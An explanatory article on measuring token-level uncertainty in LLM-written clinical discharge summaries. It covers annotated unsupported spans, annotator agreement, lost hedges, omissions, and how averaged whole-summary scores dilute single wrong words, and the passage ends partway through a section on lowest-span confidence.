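# Token-level uncertainty in LLM-written clinical summaries, and why whole-summary scores fall short

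## What does it mean to measure uncertainty in a clinical summary?

Uncertainty quantification assigns numbers to a model's output to indicate how confident the model is in it. For a large language model (LLM) that summarises hospital records, these numbers could help a reader decide which statements to check. Most words in these summaries are right, but a few are wrong, such as a dose, a side of the body, or an adjective that the record does not contain. A reader therefore needs scores for individual words, but most existing methods score the text as a whole.

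### From hospital record to patient summary

A discharge summary records the test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up from a hospital stay. Clinicians usually write it by searching the electronic record by hand, and about 80% of that record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Some hospitals now use LLMs for part of this work. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a trial in a Dutch academic hospital, where blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries. They rated the LLM's summaries about as correct as the physicians', but trusted 85.3% of the LLM's summaries, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'.

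The main narrative section of an American discharge note is the Brief Hospital Course (BHC). *What's in a Summary?* (2021) describes it as a mandatory section that covers what staff did for the patient, why they did it, and what should happen next. Doctors write it in dense shorthand for other professionals. A separate section, the Discharge Instructions, is for the patient and uses plain language.

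In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues took both sections from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of 331,793 de-identified notes from a Boston hospital, and had LLMs produce the patient's text from the BHC. The LLMs had to shorten the BHC, which averages 552 words, to a patient's text that averages 113, and put clinical shorthand into plain language. For example, "Diuresed with lasix gtt" has to become something about medication that removes excess fluid. Here the BHC is the source record and the patient's text is the summary, which some researchers also call a discharge summary. The roles differ across projects. In *A dataset and benchmark for hospital course summarization* (2024), the model has to write the BHC.

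### Tokens, surprisal and entropy

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, while rarer words are split into several. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, but *Large language models for mental health* (2024) gives the example of "antidepressants", which is still split into "antidepress" and "ants". Medical terms are often split into more pieces. In *MedEIR* (2025), one general-purpose tokenizer splits "electrocardiogram" into four tokens and "acetaminophen" into five (ace, tam, ino, ph, en), so a single drug name can have five separate uncertainty scores.

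At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything that comes before: the instructions, the source record and the summary so far. To write, the software picks one token, often the most probable, appends it and repeats the step. Two standard measures of uncertainty come straight from these probabilities:

- surprisal of the token x at position i = −log p(x | record, earlier tokens)
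- entropy at position i = −Σ p(v | record, earlier tokens) · log p(v | record, earlier tokens), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Surprisal depends on which token appears in the text, while entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads its probability before that token appears. With base-2 logarithms, both are measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 then has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

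A version of Llama 2 that Hegselmann and colleagues trained summarised a synthetic record of a woman with heart failure and pneumonia. It wrote that she had "a mild pneumonia", although the record does not give its severity. The table scores a shortened version of that sentence, and all the numbers in the table are invented.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Backed by the record? |
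|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| had | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| a | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | yes |
| mild | 0.125 | 3.0 | 1.75 | no |
| pneum | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| onia | 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.1 | yes |
| . | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | yes |

The entropy at "mild" is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits, based on an invented distribution in which "lung" has probability 1/2, "pneum" 1/4, and "mild" and "severe" 1/8 each. In this example the unsupported word has the highest surprisal, as one would hope. But "had" comes second, though nothing is wrong with it, because "developed" or "caught" would have worked as well. The score of "onia" is close to zero because spelling allows hardly any other token after "pneum", so the low score isn't evidence for the diagnosis.

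### The writing model and the scoring model

A researcher can also compute these numbers for an existing text, using a method called teacher forcing. The researcher feeds the text through a model and records the probability the model gives to each next token, without having it generate anything. Because each prediction depends only on the tokens before it, a single pass covers the whole summary.

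The model whose probabilities the researcher reads (the scoring model) can differ from the model that produced the text (the writing model). *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) used 17 other models to score biographies that ChatGPT had written. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) used six models to score 200 patient summaries, none of which those models had written. Doctors wrote 100 of the summaries, so those have no writing model.

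Uncertainty scores mean something different when the model that computes them did not write the summary. Software that always picks the most probable token will rarely produce a high-surprisal word at a low-entropy position, but such words can easily appear when a separate model scores the text. Suppose the scoring model gives "left" a probability of 0.97 and "right" 0.03, and the summary has "right". The entropy is only 0.2 bits, but the surprisal is 5.1 bits. Xiao and colleagues describe uncertainty quantification as "a form of self-assessment", which fits only when the same model writes and scores the text. In their experiments, the scores reflect how well a text matches the predictions of a model that did not write it.

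### Unsure, unsupported, false or hedged

Four different conditions can make a statement in a summary "uncertain", and each can occur without the other three.

A model can be uncertain about which words to use even when the facts are clear. Suppose the record states that the patient has pneumonia, and the model divides its probability evenly between "pneumonia" and "lung infection". Entropy is high, but both wordings are true and supported by the record, and the doctors had no doubt about the diagnosis. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states that the same meaning can be expressed in many ways, so a token's probability mixes variation in wording with uncertainty about the facts.

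*The text is unsupported.* The Llama 2 summary of the synthetic record also advised the patient to increase her metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1000 mg twice a day. The record mentions only a suggestion to increase it. Even if her doctor had chosen this dose at the bedside, making the advice correct and the doctor certain, the record would not support it. A model might still give "1000" a high probability because the dose is common.

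Hegselmann and colleagues treated the BHC as the only ground truth about the patient, though they accepted general medical advice. They caution that unsupported facts are common in doctors' own summaries and usually aren't errors, since a doctor may know something that is recorded elsewhere in the chart or not at all. By contrast, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) studied news summaries and separated *intrinsic* hallucinations, which distort information in the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. How likely an unsupported statement is to be false therefore depends on who wrote it and how much of the record the annotators saw.

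*The text is false.* Suppose the BHC mistakenly places a shadow in the left lung when the X-ray showed it in the right. A faithful summary repeats "left". The statement is wrong even though the model is confident, the BHC supports the word and no clinician expressed doubt. Checking the summary against the BHC cannot reveal this kind of error.

Uncertainty in a summary can come from the clinician. If the record and the summary both say "possible pneumonia", the summary reports the state of the diagnosis accurately, and the model may have given "possible" a probability close to 1. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorts such phrases into five levels, from "certain absent" through "probable", "possible" and "indeterminate" to conditions that a note mentions only as something to check for. The paper then tests three LLMs on summarising or rewriting clinical documents. Without an instruction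 to preserve hedges, the models kept the original level for fewer than half of the conditions they carried into the output, and stated roughly two in five as definite. When "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia", the summary expresses a certainty that the record does not support.

Researchers use a model's uncertainty to look for unsupported text because the two often occur together. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models produce plausible falsehoods when they are unsure. However, models can also be wrong with high certainty. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested three models on general-knowledge questions and examined the errors each model made despite being able to answer correctly when asked directly. Between 9% and 43% of those errors came with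 high certainty, so a detector that relies on low confidence will miss them.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a hallucination as a *confident* error, meaning wrong information given without appropriate qualification. By this definition, a model that flags its doubt has not hallucinated, even if it is wrong. Xiao and colleagues cite the definition to separate uncertainty quantification from hallucination detection, but they grade their token scores against text that experts marked as unsupported. Their results therefore measure how well the scores predict unsupported text.

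### Grading a score

In this kind of test, each item needs a label, here "supported" or "unsupported", and a score. Three measures are common in the literature.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported items that the method flags. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, the share of all items that are unsupported, so the same AUPRC can be poor on one dataset and good on another.

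Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated method gives each of 100 tokens a 20% chance of being unsupported, about 20 of them should turn out to be unsupported.

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, so a method can do well on them even when its probabilities are far off. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an example from a question-answering test. Perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal per token, ranked answers better than the probability of the whole answer did, with an AUROC of 71.0 against 67.6 on a scale of 100. But it had a larger expected calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed frequency), at 73.9 against 52.4.

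### From the whole summary to the single token

An uncertainty method can score units of text of different sizes. A clinical summary might include the sentence "You had a mild pneumonia and should increase your metformin to 1000 mg."

| Level | What receives a score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | the whole text | the complete summary |
| Sentence | one sentence | the sentence above |
| Claim | a short statement, extracted from the text, that a reader can check by itself | "The pneumonia was mild." |
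| Span | a run of neighbouring tokens | "1000 mg" |
| Token | one unit of the model's vocabulary | "mild" |

*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these levels on one sentence: "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The correct year for the physics prize is 1903. The sequence-level score of 0.52 averages the right and wrong parts, so it doesn't show a reader which part to correct. The span-level scores of 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901" show where the mistake is. Token-level scores are more fine-grained, but "physicist" gets a moderate score even though it is correct, because other words could easily have been used instead.

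Scores for small units combine easily into scores for larger ones. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores within each name or phrase, and *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) aggregates token scores into scores for claims. However, token scores cannot be recovered from their average.

That asymmetry matters because errors in clinical summaries are sparse. In the summaries that Xiao and colleagues scored, experts had marked 7.33% of the tokens in doctor-written summaries and 2.05% of those in LLM-written ones as unsupported. The LLM figure is about one token in fifty, too few to change a whole-summary average much. A token-level method has to find those tokens without also flagging every "had" that could have been another verb.

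## What errors occur in clinical summaries, and how well do experts agree on them?

Those two percentages are based on labels from Hegselmann and colleagues, who had two annotators mark the unsupported spans in 200 patient summaries. Researchers still test detectors on these labels, as Xiao and colleagues did in 2026. The results depend on what the annotators counted as an error and how consistently they found it.

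### How the 200 summaries came about

Doctors wrote half of the summaries. Hegselmann and colleagues started with 100,175 pairs of BHC and patient's text, and kept the 26,178 in which the BHC had at most 4,000 characters and the patient's text at least 600. The limit on the BHC saved the annotators reading time, and the minimum for the patient's text gave them more to check. A random 100 of these pairs make up the dataset Hallucinations-MIMIC-DI (DI stands for Discharge Instructions).

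LLMs wrote the other half, called Hallucinations-Generated-DI. The researchers took 20 records and summarised each one with five set-ups:

- Llama 2 70B after training on 100 doctor-written summaries
- Llama 2 70B after training on the same 100 summaries, minus their unsupported facts
- GPT-4 with five doctor-written summaries as examples in the prompt
- GPT-4 with five cleaned summaries as examples
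- GPT-4 with no examples

The 100 generated summaries therefore describe only 20 hospital stays, which matters when a researcher divides them into training and test data.

The annotators were two German medical students in their sixth year, who had passed their second state examination and were working in a hospital. They practised on twelve examples, labelled the summaries separately, and then settled their differences by discussion. Each spent 30 hours labelling the doctors' summaries and 20 hours on the generated ones, or 12 to 18 minutes per summary. The discussions took another ten hours. (These figures add up to 60 hours each, though the paper's introduction gives 70.)

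### What counted as an error

Hegselmann and colleagues adapted Thomson and Reiter's method for checking computer-generated reports. Thomson and Reiter let annotators look facts up on the internet, but Hegselmann and colleagues allowed only the BHC as evidence about the patient.

The annotators marked the shortest run of words that someone would have to replace to make the sentence correct. Which words these are depends on the record, so the same word can be an error in one summary and acceptable in another. For example, a summary might say "After the surgery, we transitioned you to oral oxycodone". If the record describes a switch to a different oral drug, only "oxycodone" is wrong. If it describes a switch to a drug that isn't oral, the error is "oral oxycodone". If it mentions no switch at all, the error starts at "transitioned".

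Each span received one of eleven labels. The examples in the table come from the annotators' guidelines.

| Label | Example of an error | Doctor-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | a broken collarbone that the record does not mention | 52 | 27 |
| Unsupported procedure | a filter placed in a vein | 19 | 4 |
| Unsupported medication | a 5 mg dose of a blood thinner, when the record gives no dose | 34 | 10 |
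| Unsupported time | six weeks in a sling, when the record gives no duration | 35 | 2 |
| Unsupported location | a possible clot in the "right" leg, when the record gives no side | 29 | 12 |
| Unsupported number | a pacemaker rate of 50, when the record gives no rate | 7 | 3 |
| Unsupported name | a hospital service that the record does not name | 18 | 5 |
| Unsupported word | a "drain" that the patient supposedly goes home with | 76 | 44 |
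| Unsupported other | anything that fits no other label | 1 | 0 |
| Contradicted fact | a dose of 81 mg, when the record gives 300 mg | 15 | 7 |
| Incorrect fact | permission to drive after a seizure | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 286 | 114 |

That is 2.86 spans per doctor-written summary and 1.14 per generated one.

"Unsupported word" is the most common label in both sets. The annotators used it for single words, for phrases that fit no other label, and for spans that mixed several kinds of error. One example is "lab test showed an increased risk of bleeding", when neither the test nor the risk is in the record. A detector that checks only drug names and numbers would miss many of these spans.

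The labels don't distinguish errors by how much harm they could cause. In the synthetic example with the "mild" pneumonia and the 1000 mg of metformin, Llama 2 also told the patient to adjust her "other" diabetes medications, although the record lists only metformin, and to continue her antibiotics at home, although the record describes a five-day course and discharge on the fifth day. Hegselmann and colleagues considered everything except "mild" to be the kind of reasonable advice that is common in patient summaries. But a patient who doubles a dose could come to more harm than one who reads a wrong adjective.

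The generated set also mostly reflects one old model, Llama 2, whose two set-ups account for 83 of the 114 spans. The three GPT-4 set-ups account for only 31, across 60 summaries. Some of Llama 2's errors probably came from its training examples, which contained facts that were missing from the BHC. When the researchers removed those facts, unsupported spans in its 20 summaries fell from 52 to 31.

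### Why an unsupported fact is often correct

The doctors' summaries contain more than twice as many unsupported spans as the generated ones, but this doesn't show that the doctors were less accurate, because they knew more than the BHC contains. The sections before the patient's text in the same note together average 2,089 words, nearly four times the length of the BHC alone, and some plans change just before discharge. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that checking against only the BHC probably overstates the hallucinations in doctors' summaries.

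Xiao and colleagues give an example from a patient with double vision. The BHC excerpt mentions a prescription for artificial tears, and the doctor's summary adds "4 times a day to both eyes". The annotators marked unsupported location and medication details. The doctor probably knew how often the patient should use the drops, so a detector that flags these words would match the labels without finding anything for a clinician to correct.

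For the generated summaries, the label is closer to what a reader would call an error. The LLM received only the BHC, so a specific detail that goes beyond it is a guess, even if it is right.

The annotators also had to decide how much a writer may infer. They accepted "You had pain" if the record described a severe injury, and a mention of two blood-thinning drugs if it described a drug-eluting stent (a tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine), because any doctor would know that these go together. They did not accept the name of a specific epilepsy service if the record mentioned only a brain-wave test. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference differs from fabrication. It cites an evaluation that found hallucination rates of 15–35% in clinical notes, but objects that such studies typically used criteria that did not allow for inference. More lenient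 criteria would give a lower rate for the same notes.

### How far the annotators agreed

Hegselmann and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on the number of errors in each summary and on where those errors were. For the number, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the position, they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. They treated one annotator's spans as the correct answers and scored the other's against them.

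| Agreement between the annotators | Doctor-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors per summary (alpha) | 0.629 | 0.826 |
| Overlap of spans, any label (F1) | 0.479 | 0.440 |
| Overlap of spans, same label (F1) | 0.245 | 0.271 |

The annotators agreed fairly well on how many errors a generated summary contained, but much less on where the errors were. Disagreement about location would matter little for a sequence-level score, but a token-level score depends on the position of each error.

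Some of the disagreement is only about boundaries. One annotator might mark a negation while the other marks the noun it applies to. The annotators therefore also counted matches by hand during their discussions. Both had found 59% of the errors in the final list for the generated summaries and 54% for the doctors' summaries. Only one had found the rest. They also discarded some of their original marks, including about a third of one annotator's marks on the generated summaries.

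The final labels are probably more complete than these figures suggest. In each generated summary, one annotator found an average of 0.80 errors that are in the final list, the other found 1.01, and both found 0.67 of the same ones. If the two had missed errors independently, the true number would be about 0.80 × 1.01 / 0.67 = 1.21 per summary, close to the 1.14 in the final list. But independence is an optimistic assumption. Both annotators could easily overlook the same subtle error, and a detector that found it would then be marked wrong.

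More experienced annotators can also disagree. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had two clinicians check 228 sentences from 16 hospital-course summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. One clinician marked 12 sentences as unsupported and the other marked 6. They agreed on only 4 of these, an F1 of 0.44. On the same model's notes from doctor-patient conversations, two clinicians reached an F1 of 0.80. Hospital courses may be harder to check because their sources are longer, but a dozen marked sentences are too few to be sure.

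### Can an LLM do the marking?

Hegselmann and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to find the errors by copying each summary and tagging the unsupported parts. Software then matched the tags to the original text. With the best prompt, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 20.4 out of 100 on the doctors' summaries and 16.2 on the generated ones. It found about a fifth of the errors, and at least four-fifths of its marks were wrong. A simpler program that flagged every medical term missing from the record did worse, at 10.2 and 5.8.

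GPT-4 found more than half of the unsupported numbers, though the two sets contained only ten. It found only about a tenth of the spans labelled "unsupported word". A number is easy to look up in the record, while a misplaced adjective or a phrase that mixes several errors requires closer reading.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label whole sentences and compared its labels with the clinicians'. On the hospital courses, GPT-5's average F1 against the clinicians was 0.48, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other. On the notes from conversations, it was 0.56, well below the clinicians' 0.80. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's because whole sentences are easier to label than exact spans. Xiao and colleagues returned to Hegselmann's span labels in 2026, but trained a classifier on a model's internal signals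 instead of asking an LLM to mark the text.

### Lost hedges

Some errors come from a missing word, as when a summary changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". A scoring model may well give "pneumonia" a high probability because the word appears in the record. None of Hegselmann's eleven labels is specifically for certainty, so an annotator would have to treat the diagnosis as unsupported or contradicted, or leave it unmarked.

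Du and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b for lost hedges. The benchmark has 1,200 clinical documents and 9,184 pairs of a condition and the phrase that conveys its certainty. The models wrote summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients, with and without an instruction to preserve hedges. The percentages below are out of the conditions that a model kept in its text, and each range covers the three models.

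| Task | Instruction to preserve hedges? | Kept the original level | Stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for clinicians | no | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for clinicians | yes | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Plain-language version | no | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Plain-language version | yes | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The instruction helped more with the summaries for clinicians than with those for patients, who are least able to notice a lost hedge. The models wrongly added doubt to only about 2% of the conditions or fewer. An inability to interpret hedges does not seem to be why the models drop them. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash single sentences and asked for the level of certainty, it was right 78% of the time.

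The exact percentages call for some caution because software extracted the pairs with fixed rules, and two authors with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample correct. The figures also cover more than hedges, since about a third of the pairs are plain negations such as "no evidence of". The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the models worked on the same documents each time.

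### Omissions

Omissions are even harder for a token-level method to detect, because there is no token to score. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes an AI-generated summary from a ten-week pilot that correctly reported a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Nothing in the sentence was false, but a reader could have concluded that the infection still needed treatment. One physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

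Omissions were also more common than unsupported facts in Hegselmann's generated summaries. The annotators counted the key facts missing from each summary, but without a formal protocol or an attempt to reach consensus. The Llama 2 set-up with the original training examples left out 3.77 key facts per summary and added 2.60 unsupported spans. GPT-4 without examples left out 0.82 and added 0.45. The other three set-ups showed the same pattern.

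To find omissions, a detector has to decide which facts in the record matter and check whether the summary contains them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would draw on when writing the hospital course. The model ranks all the sentences in a new patient's notes, and an LLM checks whether the summary covers the top 100. For each of 25 hospital courses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked sentences that the LLM marked as missing. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. That figure would be lower if both clinicians had to agree, and could be higher if they reviewed a longer list.

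Experts may agree more on omissions than on unsupported text. Bedi and colleagues had clinicians check 16 hospital courses, and the F1 between the clinicians was 0.85 for omissions and 0.44 for unsupported sentences. However, each clinician marked about 260 omissions and only a handful of unsupported sentences, so the omission figure is much more stable.

### Error rates in recent evaluations

Published error rates vary widely. Bedi and colleagues cite Asgari and colleagues (2025) for the low end, with hallucination rates of 1–2% and omission rates of 3–4% in controlled settings. They cite Williams and colleagues (2025), who studied emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, for the high end. Lin and colleagues also cite a 2026 evaluation by Kahl and colleagues, in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-generated chart summaries. The table compares the Williams and Kahl studies with the Stanford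 pilot and with the hospital courses from *CARE* and *OmitEHR*.

| Summaries | Unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, GPT-4 | in 42% of summaries | in 47% of summaries |
| 147 chart summaries | 5 in total | 46 in total |
| Stanford pilot, feedback on 100 summaries | hallucinations 2%, inaccuracies 20% | 25% |
| Hospital courses, Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% of summary sentences | about 45% of important source sentences |
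| Hospital courses, Gemini 2.5 Pro | not measured | 5.6 per summary |

The 6.1% figure comes from GPT-5, and the 45% from the two clinicians' review of 16 documents. The newest writing model in the table is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and newer models may make fewer errors.

Much of the variation in error rates comes from the unit of counting. The hospital courses in the clinicians' review had about 14 sentences each. If 6.1% of sentences are unsupported and the errors fall independently, about 59% of such summaries (1 − 0.939¹⁴) contain at least one. The same model could therefore have an error rate of about 6% per sentence or 59% per summary. Studies also categorize errors differently. The Stanford physicians reported hallucinations and inaccuracies separately, but some of those inaccuracies would probably count as contradicted or unsupported facts under Hegselmann's rules.

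Omissions outnumber unsupported content in every row that has both. According to TechTarget, the Stanford researchers consider their tool's high omission rate the biggest remaining obstacle.

Reviewers also differ in how closely they read. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared LLM-written and physician-written hospital courses for 100 admissions. Physicians who revised them to a common standard changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. The researchers took this as a sign that the LLM's versions were better. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents did the editing, and that senior physicians who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated drafts. William Small, who led the study, warned that AI can convince clinicians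 that its text is correct. An error rate based on readers' corrections may therefore be too low.

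## Why does one score for the whole summary miss a single wrong word?

An automatic warning could help readers who overlook errors, and the simplest kind is one score for the whole summary. Most such scores are averages over the tokens, so one wrong word barely changes them. Even a score that always identified summaries with errors would not show the reader which word was wrong.

### Turning token scores into one number

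*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for these scores: transform each token's probability, weight the result, combine the weighted values over the text, and transform the total if necessary. The table applies four common versions to "You had a mild pneumonia.", using the invented probabilities from the first section. Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and L is the number of tokens.

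| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of surprisals | −Σ log₂ pᵢ | 9.0 bits |
| Length-normalised mean | −(1/L) Σ log₂ pᵢ | 1.29 bits |
| Perplexity | 2 to the power of the mean | 2.4 |
| Minimum token probability | the smallest pᵢ | 0.125, at "mild" |

The sum of the token surprisals is the surprisal of the whole text, and it grows with every token. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that short answers therefore automatically count as less uncertain than long ones. In patient summaries, differences in length affect the sum far more than an error does. Hegselmann and colleagues report an average length of 145 tokens with a standard deviation of 61. At one bit per token, a summary one standard deviation longer than average has a sum 61 bits higher, while a wrong word might add three or four bits.

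Dividing by the length removes most of this effect. Perplexity and the geometric mean of the token probabilities both rank texts in the same order as the mean. The geometric mean, which *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses to judge LLM-written code, is 1 divided by the perplexity, or 0.41 in the example.

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studied the sum and the mean in systems where a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one. The sum tended to pass on long outputs regardless of their quality, while the mean over-corrected and tended to pass on short ones. Both can also hide individual uncertain tokens. In one French-to-English translation, a few tokens had very low probabilities, but the output still scored fairly well because many others were predictable.

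A fifth option is to give important words more weight. TokenSAR, a method by Duan and colleagues, weights each token by how much the meaning of the answer changes without it. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to medical answers, where one long term can split into several tokens that TokenSAR might weight differently. It deletes a whole word, measures how similar the remaining text is to the original, and gives every token in the word the same relevance, rᵢ = 1 − similarity. The uncertainty of an answer is then Σ rᵢ · (−log pᵢ). The full method averages this over five sampled answers to the same question and gives more credit to answers that resemble the others.

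Wang and colleagues tested the method with seven models of about 7 billion parameters on five sets of medical questions. The average AUROC was 0.62 for the full method, 0.59 with the word weights alone and 0.56 without any weights. The word weights improved the average result on four of the five sets and worsened it on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. The gains are modest, and the texts in this task are much shorter than a hospital record.

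Relevance weights also work poorly when the wrong word is an adjective, because deleting it changes the meaning only a little. Suppose "mild" has a relevance of 0.3, both pieces of "pneumonia" have 0.8, and every other token has 0.05. The weighted mean surprisal, Σ rᵢ · (−log₂ pᵢ) / Σ rᵢ, is then 0.93 bits, lower than the plain mean of 1.29. The weighting has shifted weight to the correct diagnosis, and half of the diagnosis's weight falls on the almost certain "onia".

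### How little one token moves the average

A simple model shows how quickly averaging hides an error. Suppose two summaries have L tokens each, and one contains a single wrong token. Suppose also that token scores are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ, and that the error raises its token's score by Δ.

- The error raises the mean score of the summary by Δ/L.
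- By chance alone, the mean of each summary varies with a standard deviation of σ/√L.
- The difference between the two means therefore has a standard deviation of σ√(2/L).

The AUROC is the chance that the flawed summary has the higher mean:

AUROC = Φ( (Δ/L) / (σ√(2/L)) ) = Φ( Δ / (σ√(2L)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The effect of the error shrinks as 1/L, but the noise shrinks only as 1/√L, so the error is harder to detect in a longer text. The table uses Δ = 3.5 and σ = 1, so the wrong token scores 3.5 standard deviations above the others on average.

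| What the test compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean scores of two 145-token summaries | 0.58 |
| Mean scores of two 600-token summaries | 0.54 |
| The wrong token and one sound token | 0.99 |

The same error is very easy to detect at the token level but barely detectable in the average. A token-level detector would still make some mistakes, even at 0.99. If it flagged every token more than two standard deviations above average, it would catch 93% of the wrong tokens but also flag about three correct ones in each 145-token summary.

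The most important assumption is that an error raises surprisal at all. If it doesn't, Δ is zero and neither kind of score works. Assuming independent noise makes the average look better than it is, because whole summaries also differ from one another. A rarer disease or a doctor's unusual writing style can change the mean surprisal of a summary that contains no errors. If such differences add a standard deviation of only 0.1 to the means, the AUROC falls from 0.58 to 0.55 at 145 tokens and from 0.54 to 0.52 at 600. Real surprisals also aren't normally distributed. Many are close to zero and a few are very high, so comparing tokens directly is probably harder than it is in the model.

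Most summaries in Hegselmann's datasets have more than one wrong token. With k raised tokens, the formula becomes Φ(kΔ / (σ√(2L))), and the result depends heavily on how many tokens in each unsupported span are raised. The next table assumes summaries of 145 tokens and compares one with the average number of errors to one with none. The first column of results counts one raised token per span. The second counts every unsupported token as raised, using the shares Xiao and colleagues report (7.33% and 2.05%).

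| Summaries | One raised token per span | Every unsupported token raised |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written | 0.72 (2.86 tokens) | 0.99 (10.6 tokens) |
| LLM-written | 0.59 (1.14 tokens) | 0.73 (3.0 tokens) |

An average can therefore work well if errors are long and every piece of them is surprising. It works poorly or moderately for the LLMs' sparser errors, even under these favourable assumptions.

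### Dilution inside a single medical term

A model may often be uncertain about only the first piece of a wrong term. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a kind of poisoning by drugs that block a chemical messenger in the nervous system. The model's tokenizer splits the term into "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model was very uncertain about "Ant", but after writing it, gave the other pieces very high probabilities. The average probability was 0.754, which looks like a confident diagnosis.

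An average of five probabilities can easily hide a low one. If the last four pieces are certain, the average can't fall below 0.8, however improbable the first piece is. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low values. If the first piece has a probability of 0.05 and the other four are certain, the geometric mean is 0.55, while the ordinary average is 0.81. Both are still far above 0.05, the only one of the five probabilities that reflects the choice of diagnosis.

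This also causes trouble for token-level scores. An annotator who marks the diagnosis as wrong marks all five of its tokens, but four of them have low surprisal. A detector that relies on surprisal alone would flag only "Ant", so it would find where the error is but miss most of its tokens. A whole-summary average does worse, because it averages that one high-surprisal token with all the others in the summary.

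Ren and colleagues also tested average token probability as a way to decide when to stop a consultation. An LLM questioned a simulated patient until its confidence in a diagnosis passed a threshold. When average token probability was the measure of confidence, the consultation ended after about 5 utterances, and 24% of the diagnoses were correct. With their proposed method, in which the model checks the patient's statements against the expected symptoms, consultations lasted about 18 utterances, and 36% of the diagnoses were correct. Dilution is unlikely to be the only reason average probability did worse, since a model can also be overconfident about the first piece of a term. The benchmark also tests diagnosis and does not cover summaries.

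### Looking for the worst place instead

The best reply to the dilution argument is that a whole-summary score can be the score of the most suspicious token instead of an average. Under the assumptions of the model above, the highest token score in each summary gives an AUROC of about 0.86 at 145 tokens and 0.79 at 600, compared with 0.58 and 0.54 for the mean.

The drawback is that one odd but correct token can determine the result. A rare surname may have a low probability in an accurate sentence. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, try to reduce such false alarms by averaging over a few neighbouring tokens. Their method moves a window of three tokens through the text, takes the average probability in each window, and uses the lowest of these averages as the score:

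LSC = the minimum over j of (pⱼ + pⱼ₊₁ + pⱼ₊₂) / 3

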